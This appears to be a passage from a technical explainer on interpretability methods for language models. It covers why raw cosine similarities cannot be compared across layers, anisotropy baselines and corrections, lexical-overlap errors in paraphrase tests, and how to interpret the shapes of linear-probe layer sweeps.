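N is the number of triplets, and the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If the three distances were randomly ordered, the anchor and paraphrase would be the closest pair in one triplet out of three. A success rate well below a third therefore means that the shared words are making the wrong pair closer, whereas a rate near a third could just mean that the vectors contain little relevant information.

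The triplets came from two datasets. CounterFact consists of short factual prompts, and its distractors are about a different person or place. The researchers used 125,000 CounterFact triplets, 25 for each of 5,000 facts, though triplets about the same fact are far from independent. They also used 4,752 image captions from SugarCrepe++, without the images. SugarCrepe++ distractors replace an object, an attribute or a relation, or swap two objects or attributes.

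CounterFact and SugarCrepe++ test different things at layer 0. One CounterFact anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from". Its paraphrase, "Justin Fleming was native to", shares three of its five words, while the distractor, "Andrew Durante is originally from", shares only two. Counting shared words is enough to get this triplet right, so a success here needn't involve meaning. In SugarCrepe++, one anchor describes a child who holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake, and the distractor describes a child who looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake. The distractor only reorders the anchor's words, so with mean pooling no paraphrase can be closer to the anchor at layer 0, and the test must fail.

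The models were Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 12B, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version, and two embedding models (Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a KaLM model based on Gemma 3) trained to give texts of similar meaning similar vectors. In the four general-purpose models, mean pooling usually did better than the last token, most clearly on CounterFact. Success with mean pooling often dipped in the middle layers before recovering, while success with the last token stayed flat or rose slowly there. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, and even they often failed on SugarCrepe++.

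Part of the gap between the two readouts on CounterFact may come from how the prompts end. In the example above, the anchor and the distractor both end in "from", while the paraphrase ends in "to". At layer 0, the anchor and the distractor would therefore have the same last-token vector, and later blocks have to change this before the paraphrase can be closer to the anchor than the distractor is.

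The instruction-tuned models performed similarly to their pretrained counterparts up to about half depth, then improved faster in later layers. The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact. On SugarCrepe++, they did best when the main object of the caption changed and did poorly when only an attribute or relation changed. So even a model trained for similarity of meaning can rate a caption about "open" pizza boxes as closer to one about "closed" pizza boxes than to a true paraphrase.

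The instruction placed before the text hardly affected the shape of the curves. Rizwan and colleagues tried four versions of it with the instruction-tuned Gemma model on CounterFact and compared the curves using distance correlation, which has a maximum of 1. The average was 0.993 for mean pooling and 0.78 for the last token, with most of the variation in the second half of the network.

### Errors where token identity is hardest to read

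If the embeddings still present in the residual stream were the only cause of the errors, the errors should become rarer in layers where activations carry less information about the input token. To find those layers, Rizwan and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to recover the input token at every position. The probe transforms the activation x into z = Wx + b, computes the cosine similarity between z and every row of the embedding table, and converts the similarities into probabilities. W starts as the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, and a weak penalty discourages unnecessary changes to W. The training text was typically 3,000 Wikipedia sequences of 50 tokens each.

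A linear probe's accuracy at identifying the words in a text was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and dropped again near the end. The triplet test failed most often in the layers where the probe was least accurate, so similarity errors from shared words were most frequent there.

One explanation is that a shared word can make two texts' vectors similar even if a linear map can't recover the word from either. A cosine compares both texts at the same layer, so if the network has re-encoded "table" similarly in both, the word still makes their vectors more alike. The probe may also understate how much information about the word remains. For activations with 3,000 values, W has nine million entries, and 150,000 tokens are not many to fit them with.

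These layers may also represent meaning weakly. A triplet fails whenever the paraphrase isn't rated more similar than the text with shared words, which can happen because the shared words have too much influence or because meaning has too little. Rizwan and colleagues found a similar dip when they trained probes to tell word senses apart in the two Gemma models, and scores on standard embedding benchmarks also fell at mid-depth for many tasks. They conclude that both kinds of information weaken together there.

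A single token could cause part of the dip in the mean-pooled results. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that in the middle layers of many models, the vector at the start-of-text marker becomes up to 1,000 or even 10,000 times as long as before. That vector dominates any average that includes it. If it has length 1,000 and each of nine other tokens has length 1, every text's average points almost exactly the same way, with cosines above 0.999, and tiny differences decide the triplet. But this can't account for the drop in the token-identity probes, which read one position at a time. Rizwan and colleagues also saw the dip in the KaLM model, where their measure of how varied a text's token vectors are stayed roughly constant with depth.

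Left-to-right models have another source of similarity that doesn't depend on the embeddings persisting into later layers. If two texts begin with the same words, the vectors for those words are identical at every layer, because no token can draw on later ones. The pizza-box anchor and its distractor share their first six words. If the three remaining vectors in each text had nothing in common with any others and all vectors had the same length, the mean-pooled cosine would be 6/9, or 0.67, at every layer. The paraphrase starts with a different word, so this effect doesn't raise its similarity to the anchor.

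*Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with two of the same researchers, has an example that separates this effect from word counts. The researchers studied tools that correct a fact in a model by storing the vector of one prompt and overriding the answer for any prompt close to it. "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" shares five of its six words with both "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" and "The twin city of Portsmouth is", so a word count at layer 0 gives a tie. But the Portsmouth prompt also starts with the same four words, so in a left-to-right model the vectors for those words match at every layer. The researchers report that prompts like it are often closer to the original than true paraphrases are, so the tool applies the correction to the wrong city. After comparing layers on this kind of error, they placed their own tool at the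 second layer in all three of their models, which suggests that the errors were not simply worst at the start.

Layer 0 therefore explains why the preference for shared words exists from the start, but skipping that layer doesn't remove the preference. Rizwan and colleagues measured only the outputs of blocks, so their 2026 curves already leave out layer 0. They also used layer 40 of a DeBERTa model to test BERTScore, a common automatic score for summaries based on cosines between token vectors. For 500 news articles, they had a language model write texts that reused an article's words without conveying its content. BERTScore gave these texts scores at least as high as those of the real summaries in 64% of cases.

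A more direct way to deal with the overlap is to change which tokens are compared. In its later analyses, *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* compared only the tokens of the noun compound with those of its replacement, so the rest of the sentence no longer counted toward the cosine.

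## Why can cosine values not be compared directly between layers?

A cosine of 0.9 can indicate closely related texts at one layer and unrelated texts at another. The activations at a layer usually share a component, whatever the text, and the size of this component changes with depth. The shared component raises the cosine of every pair, even when the texts have no words in common.

Take two texts and write their activations at one layer as

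x = m + e, y = m + f

Here m is the average activation at that layer, and e and f are the parts that are individual to each text. Suppose e and f both have length s. If they spread over many dimensions, those of unrelated texts are close to right angles to m and to each other, so the only product left in x · y is m · m, or |m|². The squared length of each activation is |m|² + s², which gives

cos(x, y) = |m|² / (|m|² + s²)

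With |m| = 3 and s = 1, this is 9/10, so two unrelated texts have a cosine of 0.9.

If the texts are related, e and f have a cosine of their own, r. Writing b for the value that unrelated texts get, the formula becomes

cos(x, y) = b + (1 − b) r

The table keeps r at 0.5 and changes only the length of the common part.

| Length of m (with s = 1) | Unrelated texts | Related texts (r = 0.5) | Gap |
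|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

The related texts are equally related in every row. If the rows were successive layers, a plot of raw cosine would show these texts becoming steadily more similar, even though only m had changed.

A linear probe doesn't have this problem. Its score for a text is w · m + w · e plus a constant. Since w · m is the same for every text, the constant can absorb it, so a layer where all cosines are close to 1 may be as easy to probe as any other.

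### A random-pair baseline for each layer

A layer is isotropic if its activations point evenly in all directions, in which case random words have an average cosine of 0. The closer this average is to 1, the more anisotropic the layer is. The practice of measuring it at every layer and subtracting it goes back to Ethayarajh, who did so for ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. His adjusted self-similarity for a word w at layer ℓ is

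SelfSim*(w, ℓ) = SelfSim(w, ℓ) − (average cosine of random words at layer ℓ)

In his example, a word's vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95, and how to interpret that value depends on the baseline, the average cosine between random words. If the baseline is 0, the word's vector barely depends on context. If the baseline is 0.99, the word's vectors are less similar to each other than the vectors of random words are, so context has a large effect.

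In GPT-2, the average cosine between random words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 at layer 12. BERT and ELMo also tended to become more anisotropic with depth, although BERT's second-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last. ELMo's input layer was the only isotropic layer in the three models. After the adjustment, self-similarity fell with depth in all three models and was close to 0 at GPT-2's last layer.

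The baseline also changed what Ethayarajh could conclude about words in the same sentence. In ELMo, these words became more similar to one another in higher layers. In BERT, they became less similar, but their similarity stayed above the baseline. In GPT-2, their raw similarity was high, but about the same as that of random words. Without the baseline, it could have been mistaken for evidence that GPT-2 gives all the words in a sentence a common meaning.

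But subtraction doesn't put all layers on the same scale. Cosine can't exceed 1, so the adjusted value can't exceed 1 − b. At a baseline of 0.99, even a word whose vector never changed would score only 0.01. Part of the drop in GPT-2's last layer therefore follows from the baseline alone. In the simple model above, dividing by the available range corrects this:

r = (cos − b) / (1 − b)

For the last row of the table, this gives 0.005/0.010, which is again 0.5. It also magnifies errors, since measuring the baseline as 0.991 instead of 0.990 would lower the result to 0.44.

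### Matching the baseline to the measurement

A cosine baseline measured on single tokens is too low for averaged texts, because averaging strengthens whatever the tokens have in common. If random tokens have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, the averages of random ten-token texts have a cosine of 0.91.

Many models have a very long vector at a token near the start, which can push this baseline almost to 1. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, during debugging, averaging all token vectors gave a cosine of about 1.000 even for random pairs of words, so the first position was excluded in left-to-right models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) shows why such a token affects every text in the same way. In Qwen3-4B, once the large activation appears, the token's vector points in nearly the same direction whatever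 the input, and keeps that direction through the later layers.

The readout can matter this much in other architectures too. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tested Mamba, a non-transformer model that summarises the text so far in a running state. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, the final states had an average cosine of 0.9999, while averages of the model's token outputs had an average cosine of 0.453.

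An average baseline also doesn't show how much random pairs vary. A cosine 0.05 above the baseline is unusual if the standard deviation for random pairs is 0.01, but not if it is 0.1. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) accounts for this variation when testing whether one layer cancels what the previous layer wrote. The researchers compared what neighbouring layers of a Llama model added at different tokens, and found a mean cosine of −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033. They therefore counted a cosine as cancellation only if it was below −0.1, about three standard deviations under the mean. Their baseline is for the layers' additions and would not be valid for whole activations.

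### When a few dimensions decide the cosine

The common part m need not be spread evenly over the vector. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one term per dimension:

contribution of dimension i = u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two vectors is the sum of the contributions from each dimension. For u = (10, 1, 2) and v = (10, 2, −1), the first dimension contributes 100/105, or 0.95, and the other two contribute 0.02 and −0.02, so the cosine is 0.95. Without the first dimension, the cosine is 0.

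They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random token pairs from English Wikipedia, at every layer of four 768-dimensional models. They also removed the three largest contributors and checked how well the cosines from the remaining 765 dimensions predicted the original cosines. The last column gives this as r², the squared correlation between the cosines before and after removal.

| Model and layer | Average random-pair cosine | Share from the largest dimension | r² after removing three dimensions |
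|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.484 | 5% | 0.996 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 0 | 0.066 | 16% | 0.997 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 0 | 0.143 | 73% | 0.770 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 0 | 0.037 | 30% | 0.996 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 0.024 |

At layer 0 of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet, the cosine depends on almost all dimensions of the vector. Near the end of the same models, it depends mainly on one to three. Cosine values from different layers therefore differ in what they measure as well as in scale. The problem can also occur at layer 0, as in RoBERTa, where one dimension already contributes most of the average cosine.

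The second and fourth columns describe different effects. A dimension that is large but constant raises every cosine without changing which pairs are most similar, and subtracting a baseline corrects for this reasonably well. If the dimension varies widely between tokens, it can also affect which pairs are most similar. In XLNet's last layer, the largest dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the largest dimension were always 180, random pairs would have a cosine of about 0.99. The measured cosine is lower, at 0.884, and the r² of 0.024 shows that variation in this one dimension determines which tokens look alike far more than the other 767 dimensions do.

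These dimensions often respond to full stops or the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine between two tokens in first position was above 0.99, compared with about 0.6 for tokens in other positions.

Timkey and van Schijndel also set each dimension to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominate the cosine hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's contribution to the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. So a cosine in a late layer can depend almost entirely on dimensions that have little effect on the model's predictions.

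Removing the five dimensions that contributed most to cosine changed the conclusions about depth. The average cosine between random pairs was then at most 0.25 in every layer of every model, and words were consistently more similar to themselves than to random words. This contradicts the impression from Ethayarajh's results that GPT-2's last layer retains almost nothing of a word's identity.

Timkey and van Schijndel then compared the models' cosines with human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs, using vectors averaged over 200 to 500 sentences per word. Raw cosines agreed poorly with the ratings in the last layers of several models. When the researchers standardised the vectors by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the later layers agreed with the ratings as well as the middle layers did, or better. The poor raw agreement therefore may not mean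 that the last layers lose word meaning. Standardising helped at nearly every layer except the early ones of BERT.

### Near 1 in some recent models, 0.2 in others

High anisotropy also occurs in models released after 2019. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured the cosine between 5,000 random pairs of activations at each layer of 21 base models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They report an average above 0.85 at mid-depth in every model, and of at least 0.99 in some layers of the OPT and Qwen3 models. In four of the families, the average rose quickly after the input, stayed high for most of the network and dropped sharply in the last two layers. The fifth, XGLM, varied more, and the average in one of its models dipped to 0.57 partway through.

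A raw cosine curve with this shape is therefore hard to interpret. *TokDrift* (2025) changed the naming or spacing in pieces of code and compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations before and after. Similarity was close to 0 at the input, high and mostly stable in the middle layers, and lower again at the output. Random pairs follow a similar curve in the Qwen3 models that Holmström and colleagues studied, so the shape alone doesn't show that the middle layers represent the two versions as the same code. Only a gap between this curve and a random-pair curve, measured in the same model at the same kind of token, would support that reading.

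Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through three models and compared the final-token vectors at each layer. The average cosine was around 0.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and around 0.8 for Pythia-6.9B, and it changed little with depth until the last layer. It dropped there, most visibly in Pythia, probably because the models apply normalisation at the end.

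The two studies tested different models, which may account for some of the difference in their results. They also chose tokens differently. Schulte and Rügamer used only the last token of each prompt, while Holmström and colleagues sampled tokens from throughout short sentences in ten languages. If half of Schulte and Rügamer's prompts end in a full stop, a quarter of their pairs compare two full stops, which have identical token embeddings before the first block.

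Cosine values also depend on whether the two tokens come from the same prompt. Schulte and Rügamer point out that Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) saw cosines rise through the layers of a Llama model when they compared tokens within one prompt. This rise is expected because the model updates such tokens together and they draw on the same context. The rise disappeared when the tokens came from different prompts. A shared prompt can't explain Holmström and colleagues' high values, however, because random pairs from about a thousand sentences rarely come from the same sentence.

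Very large first-token activations can't explain average cosines as high as 0.99 either. If sentences average 30 tokens, only about 7% of random pairs include a first token. For the average to reach 0.99, the other 93% must still have cosines close to 1.

Ordinary tokens might instead align with the first token's direction. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, other tokens gradually align with the "sink" token, an early token that attracts much of the attention. If every token had a cosine of *a* with that direction, random pairs would average at least *a*². An average of 0.99 would allow almost complete alignment, but an average of 0.2 limits *a* to about 0.45, so the final tokens that Schulte and Rügamer measured can't have aligned very closely with any one direction. Running both samples of text through the same model would show how much of the difference comes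 from the tokens rather than the models.

Different text samples have produced different layer-by-layer cosine curves for the same model. At layer 8 of GPT-2, Ethayarajh measured a cosine of roughly 0.6, while Timkey and van Schijndel measured 0.46 using longer passages.

### Four measures of sharing between languages

Holmström and colleagues wanted to know whether anisotropy distorts claims that a model represents different languages in the same way. They compared four measures of this sharing, using 1,012 sentences in ten languages:

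- CKA compares the pattern of similarities among sentences in one language with the pattern among their translations.
- ANC takes each dimension separately and measures how strongly its values for sentences correlate with its values for their translations.
- GMM dominance keeps only the directions that hold 98% of the variance and fits a bell-shaped cloud to each language. The score is the share of tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own.
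- ILO checks how often a token's five nearest neighbours, ranked by cosine, come from other languages.

As an outside check, the researchers trained each model on tasks in English and tested it in other languages. A model's transfer score is its average result over five tasks.

| Model | Random-pair cosine | Directions for 98% of variance | CKA | ANC | GMM dominance | ILO | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
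| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

XGLM, a multilingual model, and OPT, whose training data were mostly English, get similar scores on GMM dominance. High scores on this measure are also misleading. In every model with a high score, the procedure kept only two directions at the highest-scoring layer. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language at each layer. In high-scoring layers, the probes performed at chance on those two directions but were 96–99% accurate on the rest of the vector. Tokens from different languages looked mixed because the measure had discarded the directions that separate the languages.

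First tokens with very large activations could produce this collapse on their own, if the sample includes them. Suppose one token in 30 has an activation vector that is 100 times as long as the others and always points the same way. That direction then holds more than 99% of the variance, and it mainly separates first tokens from other tokens, in any language.

A high random-pair cosine doesn't imply such a collapse. In OPT-6.7B the average random-pair cosine is 0.99, yet it takes 3,477 of the 4,096 directions to hold 98% of the variance. The cosine depends on how long m is relative to the individual parts, and the number of directions depends on how those parts are spread.

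Uneven variance is a more likely cause of CKA's narrow range (0.58–0.73 over all 21 models) than the direction that all activations share. CKA gives a direction with 100 times the variance of another about 10,000 times the weight. ANC avoids this by counting every dimension equally. Holmström and colleagues attribute the narrow range to the shared direction, but their formula first subtracts the mean from every dimension, which removes a purely constant shift.

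Across the 21 models, the rank correlation with transfer was 0.90 for ILO, 0.84 for ANC, 0.52 for GMM dominance and 0.14 for CKA. Only ILO's correlation remained significant in comparisons within model families. However, there are only five families, and ILO's correlation may be high partly because mixing between languages is close to what the transfer test measures.

The results also show that anisotropy need not harm a model. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were among the most anisotropic models, yet they transferred best between languages. The language probes were at least 96% accurate on the full vector at every layer of every model, including layers where random tokens have a cosine of 0.99. Holmström and colleagues also cite Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), who found that anisotropy had limited impact on text clustering, and Rudman and Eickhoff (2024), who found that making activations less isotropic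 during fine-tuning can improve performance.

### What each correction may discard

Subtracting a baseline shifts all the cosines at a layer by the same amount, so the most similar pair stays the most similar, even if it ranks first only because of a single dimension. The other corrections change the vectors or the comparison, and can remove real information along with the distortion.

Centring subtracts the mean activation, m, from every activation. With m = (3, 0), the activations (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8 before centring and −1 after it. But m depends on which texts the researcher averages. If they are all recipes, m includes whatever recipes have in common, and centring removes it. The sample also has to be large. Centring two different activations on their own average always gives them a cosine of −1, and if n activations have similar vector lengths after centring, their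 average cosine is about −1/(n − 1).

Centring doesn't reduce the variance of a dominant dimension. If a dimension takes values around +100 or −100 after centring while the others stay near 1, almost every cosine will be close to 1 or −1. Timkey and van Schijndel found that centring brought substantial gains in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions vary most.

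Standardising solves that problem by giving every dimension the same variance, but this discards the model's own differences in how much each dimension varies. A dimension that varies by 0.01, perhaps only through noise, gets the same weight as one that varies by 10 and carries the main distinction between the texts.

Removing leading components means centring the activations and deleting the directions along which they vary most. This can delete the property under study. In reviews that differ mainly in sentiment, for example, the first direction may be sentiment. The number of directions to remove is also hard to choose. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, following an earlier recommendation of one per hundred dimensions. But removing only one worked better in RoBERTa's final layer, and no number helped much in GPT-2's final layer.

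Replacing the values in each vector with their ranks limits the influence of extreme values without requiring a large sample of text. A value of 180, for example, becomes the highest of 768 ranks. Ranking improved agreement with human ratings at every layer of all four models, though often by less than standardising did. It also discards how far apart the values are, and a dominant dimension still tends to take the top or bottom rank.

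ILO uses the ranking of neighbours rather than their cosine values. Adding the same amount to every cosine does not change which five tokens are nearest, so ILO needs no baseline. However, it does not record how near they are, and every token has five nearest neighbours even in a layer where none of them is meaningfully similar to it. Centring the vectors can also change the ranking, because it changes their directions. It changed a model's peak ILO score by at most 0.010 for single tokens and by up to 0.127 for averaged sentences, where the common part has more weight.

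## What can the shape of a layer sweep show?

A layer sweep shows at which depths a probe can read a property, but not how the property became readable, because different processes in the network can produce the same curve. Since each layer has its own probe, the probes at two neighbouring layers can also both reach 95% accuracy while relying on different information.

### Flat, rising and falling curves

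When accuracy is high from layer 0 onward, as it was for Leung's adjectives, the simplest explanation is that the label can be predicted from individual words, and the residual stream carries information about those words through the network. But the middle layers may also have computed the property in a form that no longer depends on particular words. The curve would look the same, because accuracy was already too high at layer 0 to rise further. To distinguish these cases, a researcher could train a probe at a middle layer on "wonderful" and "terrible" and test it on "not wonderful" and "not terrible". If the probe classifies the negated phrases correctly, it is using more than the identity of the adjective.

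A gradual rise in accuracy, as in Leung's negation experiment, may mean that each block adds a little to the answer, or it may be an average over sentences that each change suddenly, but at different layers. Suppose the network resolves short sentences at layer 3, medium ones at layer 6 and long ones at layer 9, and that each group is a third of the test set. Accuracy on a yes-or-no label is then 50% up to layer 2, 67% from layer 3, 83% from layer 6 and 100% from layer 9.

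Accuracy can also rise because a weak signal becomes clearer. Suppose a probe's scores for the two classes are normally distributed around +1 and −1. The probe is right 69% of the time if the standard deviation is 2, 84% if it is 1, and 98% if it is 0.5. Blocks could produce this whole rise just by amplifying an existing difference or cancelling unrelated variation, without computing anything new about the property.

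For Leung's negation prompts, the averaged layer-0 vector already determined the label, which depends on whether "not" is present and which adjective is used. A small neural network could in principle combine these two facts, but a linear probe can't. The rise in probe accuracy therefore shows the label becoming linearly readable, and a more flexible probe might have produced a flat curve from the same activations.

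A curve that peaks and then declines has at least as many explanations. Later blocks may overwrite the property as they prepare to predict the next token. Or the property may remain but be surrounded by more unrelated variation, the reverse of the example above. A small decline, like the one or two extra mistakes in the deepest layers of Leung's adjective curve, may just be noise.

Where a peak falls also depends on the measure. Ramezani, Schilling and Krauss (2025), in *Analysis of argument structure constructions in the large language model BERT*, studied sentence patterns such as the ditransitive ("She gave him a book") and the resultative ("She painted the wall red"). They measured how tightly sentences with the same pattern cluster by comparing the average distance within a pattern to the average distance between patterns. At BERT's classification token, clustering was best in layers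 2 to 4, weakened in layers 5 to 7 and then partly recovered. A linear probe on the same activations stayed above 90% throughout, dipping only slightly in the middle layers, so it could still identify the patterns where clustering was weaker.

Clustering also peaked at different layers for different tokens. The peak was at layer 2 for the classification token and at layer 10 for the direct object. A researcher who took the peak as the layer where BERT detects the pattern would get a different answer for each token.

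### When a jump only means that the words have arrived

Some curves start at chance at layer 0 and are close to their maximum one or two blocks later. The first blocks may have computed useful features, such as phrases built from neighbouring words. But if the probe is applied to a token that is the same in every text, the jump may only mean that attention has copied information about the other words to that token's position.

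Very little processing is needed for this. Suppose one attention head at the classification token spreads its attention evenly over the n tokens of a text. Leaving aside normalisation, position vectors and the feed-forward layer, the vector there becomes

h_1 = c + (V h_0,1 + … + V h_0,n)/n

where c is the constant layer-0 vector and V is the matrix that the head applies to each token before passing it on. A probe with weights w then computes

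w · h_1 = w · c + (s_1 + … + s_n)/n, with s_i = w · V h_0,i

This is the same weighted word list that a mean-pooled probe uses at layer 0, so accuracy that appears to come from the first block may already have been achievable at layer 0. Leung's accuracy curve was flat, but if all his adjective prompts had ended in a full stop and he had probed that token instead of the mean, the curve would have started at 50% and might have jumped to 100% within a block or two. Scoring a probe on the input mean as well as the chosen token would show that the first block was not needed for that accuracy.

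A probe given only one word's layer-0 embedding is at a disadvantage if the answer depends on neighboring words, even if the word varies between inputs. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues tested whether probes can recover a sentence's parse tree, its nested division into phrases, in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023). They trained BERT-type models on artificial text generated from a grammar of English, so that the models could not use meaning as a clue to structure.

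For each word i, the probe predicts

depth(i, i+1) − depth(i−1, i)

Here depth(i, i+1) is the depth in the tree of the smallest phrase containing both words. In "the cat chased the mouse", the whole sentence is at depth 0, "the cat" and "chased the mouse" are at depth 1, and "the mouse" is at depth 2. The smallest phrase containing "cat" and "chased" is the whole sentence, and the smallest containing "the" and "cat" is "the cat", so the value for "cat" is 0 − 1 = −1. For "chased" it is 1 − 0 = 1. The predictions for all the words are enough to rebuild a tree.

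The value depends on both neighbours of a word, but the probe receives only the vectors of the word itself and a start or end marker. At layer 0, these give it only one word and its position. The rebuilt trees had an F1 score below 41%. F1 combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases that were found. Right-branching, a trivial method that ignores the words and always groups each one with everything to its right, scores just under 40% on a standard collection of parsed English sentences. At the best layer of a 12-layer model, a linear probe reached 71% on the artificial text and 69% on the real sentences.

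Zhao and colleagues conclude from the gap between layer 0 and the best layer that the later activations contain meaningful syntactic information. But a separate one-block model reached 63% on both kinds of text, about three quarters of the way from the layer-0 score to the 12-layer model's best. Within the 12-layer model, the probe's accuracy on individual words of real sentences also rose mostly in the first block. The table includes a control task that assigns each word type a random label.

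| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing accuracy | 0.606 | 0.760 | 0.789 | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.801 | 0.799 |
| Random-label accuracy | 0.758 | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0.626 | 0.608 | 0.595 | 0.608 |
| Selectivity | −0.152 | 0.083 | 0.144 | 0.170 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.191 |

The first block accounts for 0.154 of the total rise of 0.197 in parsing accuracy. Some of this jump may come from copying, since a single attention step can bring a word's position information about its neighbours, which the layer-0 probe lacked. Giving the layer-0 probe the neighbouring embeddings as well would show how much of the jump comes from copying. Real parsing could also contribute, since one block can do more than copy.

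Selectivity rises more steeply than parsing accuracy, increasing by 0.358 between layers 0 and 9. The gain in parsing accuracy accounts for 0.195 of this, and the fall in random-label accuracy accounts for the other 0.163. Nearly half of the rise therefore occurs because word identity becomes harder to read, which would happen even if the parsing probe had not improved.

A second experiment by Zhao and colleagues compares layer 0 with later layers more fairly. Their probe received the vectors of a span's first and last words and predicted how likely the span was to form a phrase, as calculated by a standard parsing algorithm. For two-word spans, the layer-0 probe therefore received every word, but layer 12 still did much better. With a small neural network as the probe, the layer-12 predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the algorithm's values for two-word spans and 0.77 for ten-word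 spans. The one-block model reached 0.88 and 0.68, so a single block was again enough for most of the correlation, though the extra depth helped more with long spans.

### From 25% to over 90% in one layer

Ramezani and colleagues illustrate the constant-token problem. They had GPT-4 write 2,000 sentences, 500 for each of four patterns, and trained a linear classifier to identify the pattern from one token at a time. At layer 0, the classifier scored 25%, the same as guessing, on the classification token and on determiners such as "the", but did better than chance on subjects, verbs and objects. The sentences and the layer were the same in all five tests, so whether layer 0 appeared to contain information about the pattern depended only on the choice of token.

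The verb is informative because some words are specific to one pattern, such as "give" in ditransitives, as Ramezani and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend repeating the test with invented words or less typical verbs. Their paper is also inconsistent about where the jump in accuracy occurs. According to the caption of the accuracy plot, every token is above 90% from layer 1 onward, but according to the abstract, accuracy is at chance in layer 1 and above 90% from layer 2. It is therefore unclear whether the jump required one block or two.

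In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, Liu and Wu (2026) ran a similar test on 800 sentences from published fiction. Their four patterns include the way construction, as in "He fought his way to the top". They report about 25% accuracy at "Layer 1" and over 90% at Layer 2 for every token they probed: the classification token, subject, verb, object and determiner. They take this as evidence that BERT has encoded the patterns in a linearly readable form by Layer 2.

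This jump is hard to interpret because the layer numbering is unclear. Liu and Wu define layer 0 as the input embedding in their clustering analysis, which would make Layer 1 the output of the first block. They don't state whether the probe results use the same numbering, and neither possibility fits all the scores.

- If Layer 1 is the embedding layer, the classification token has to score at chance, because it is constant. The object should not. The paper describes "way" as the object of the way construction, and a probe that recognised this one word would classify a quarter of the sentences correctly. Guessing among the three remaining patterns would bring its accuracy to 0.25 + 0.75/3 = 0.5.
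- If Layer 1 is the output of the first block, every token has already drawn on the rest of the sentence. Chance-level accuracy is then surprising for all of them, and most of all for the verb and the object, whose own words are informative.

The way the sentences were collected also makes individual words unusually helpful for telling the patterns apart. Liu and Wu searched for fixed sequences of word types and then checked the results by hand. The search for the way construction required a possessive followed by "way". The resultative search required an adjective after a noun, and in one of the two corpora the ditransitive search required a pronoun after the verb. After one attention step, a probe at the classification token could use many of these clues even if the model did not represent the pattern as a whole. It is less certain that the clues would be enough to reach 90%, since adjectives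 and pronouns occur in all four patterns.

Ramezani and colleagues have some evidence against a purely word-based explanation. When they randomised the structure of the sentences within each pattern, the clusters became much weaker, which would not happen if the clusters depended only on which words were present. However, they report this for clustering and not for the probe, and the clusters could also have weakened because scrambled sentences are unlike anything BERT was trained on.

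### Readable, formed and used

Leung describes his negation result as a readout, not a localisation. The label is readable by layer 8, but the probe can't identify which parts of the network put it there. It also doesn't show whether the model then uses the label. The table separates these claims for a property at layer 8.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The property is readable at layer 8 | A probe predicts it from the activations there, on examples it has not seen |
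| The network forms it at layer 8 | Without the output of the eighth block, the property is much harder to read afterwards |
| The model uses it at layer 8 | Changing the property in the activations there changes the model's answer accordingly |

A layer sweep shows only the layer at which a probe can first read a property at the chosen token, and the network may have formed that property earlier at another token. For example, the network might combine "not" and "terrible" at the position of "terrible" by layer 5, and attention might copy the result to the final token at layer 8. The accuracy of a last-token probe would then jump at layer 8, three layers after the network formed the property.

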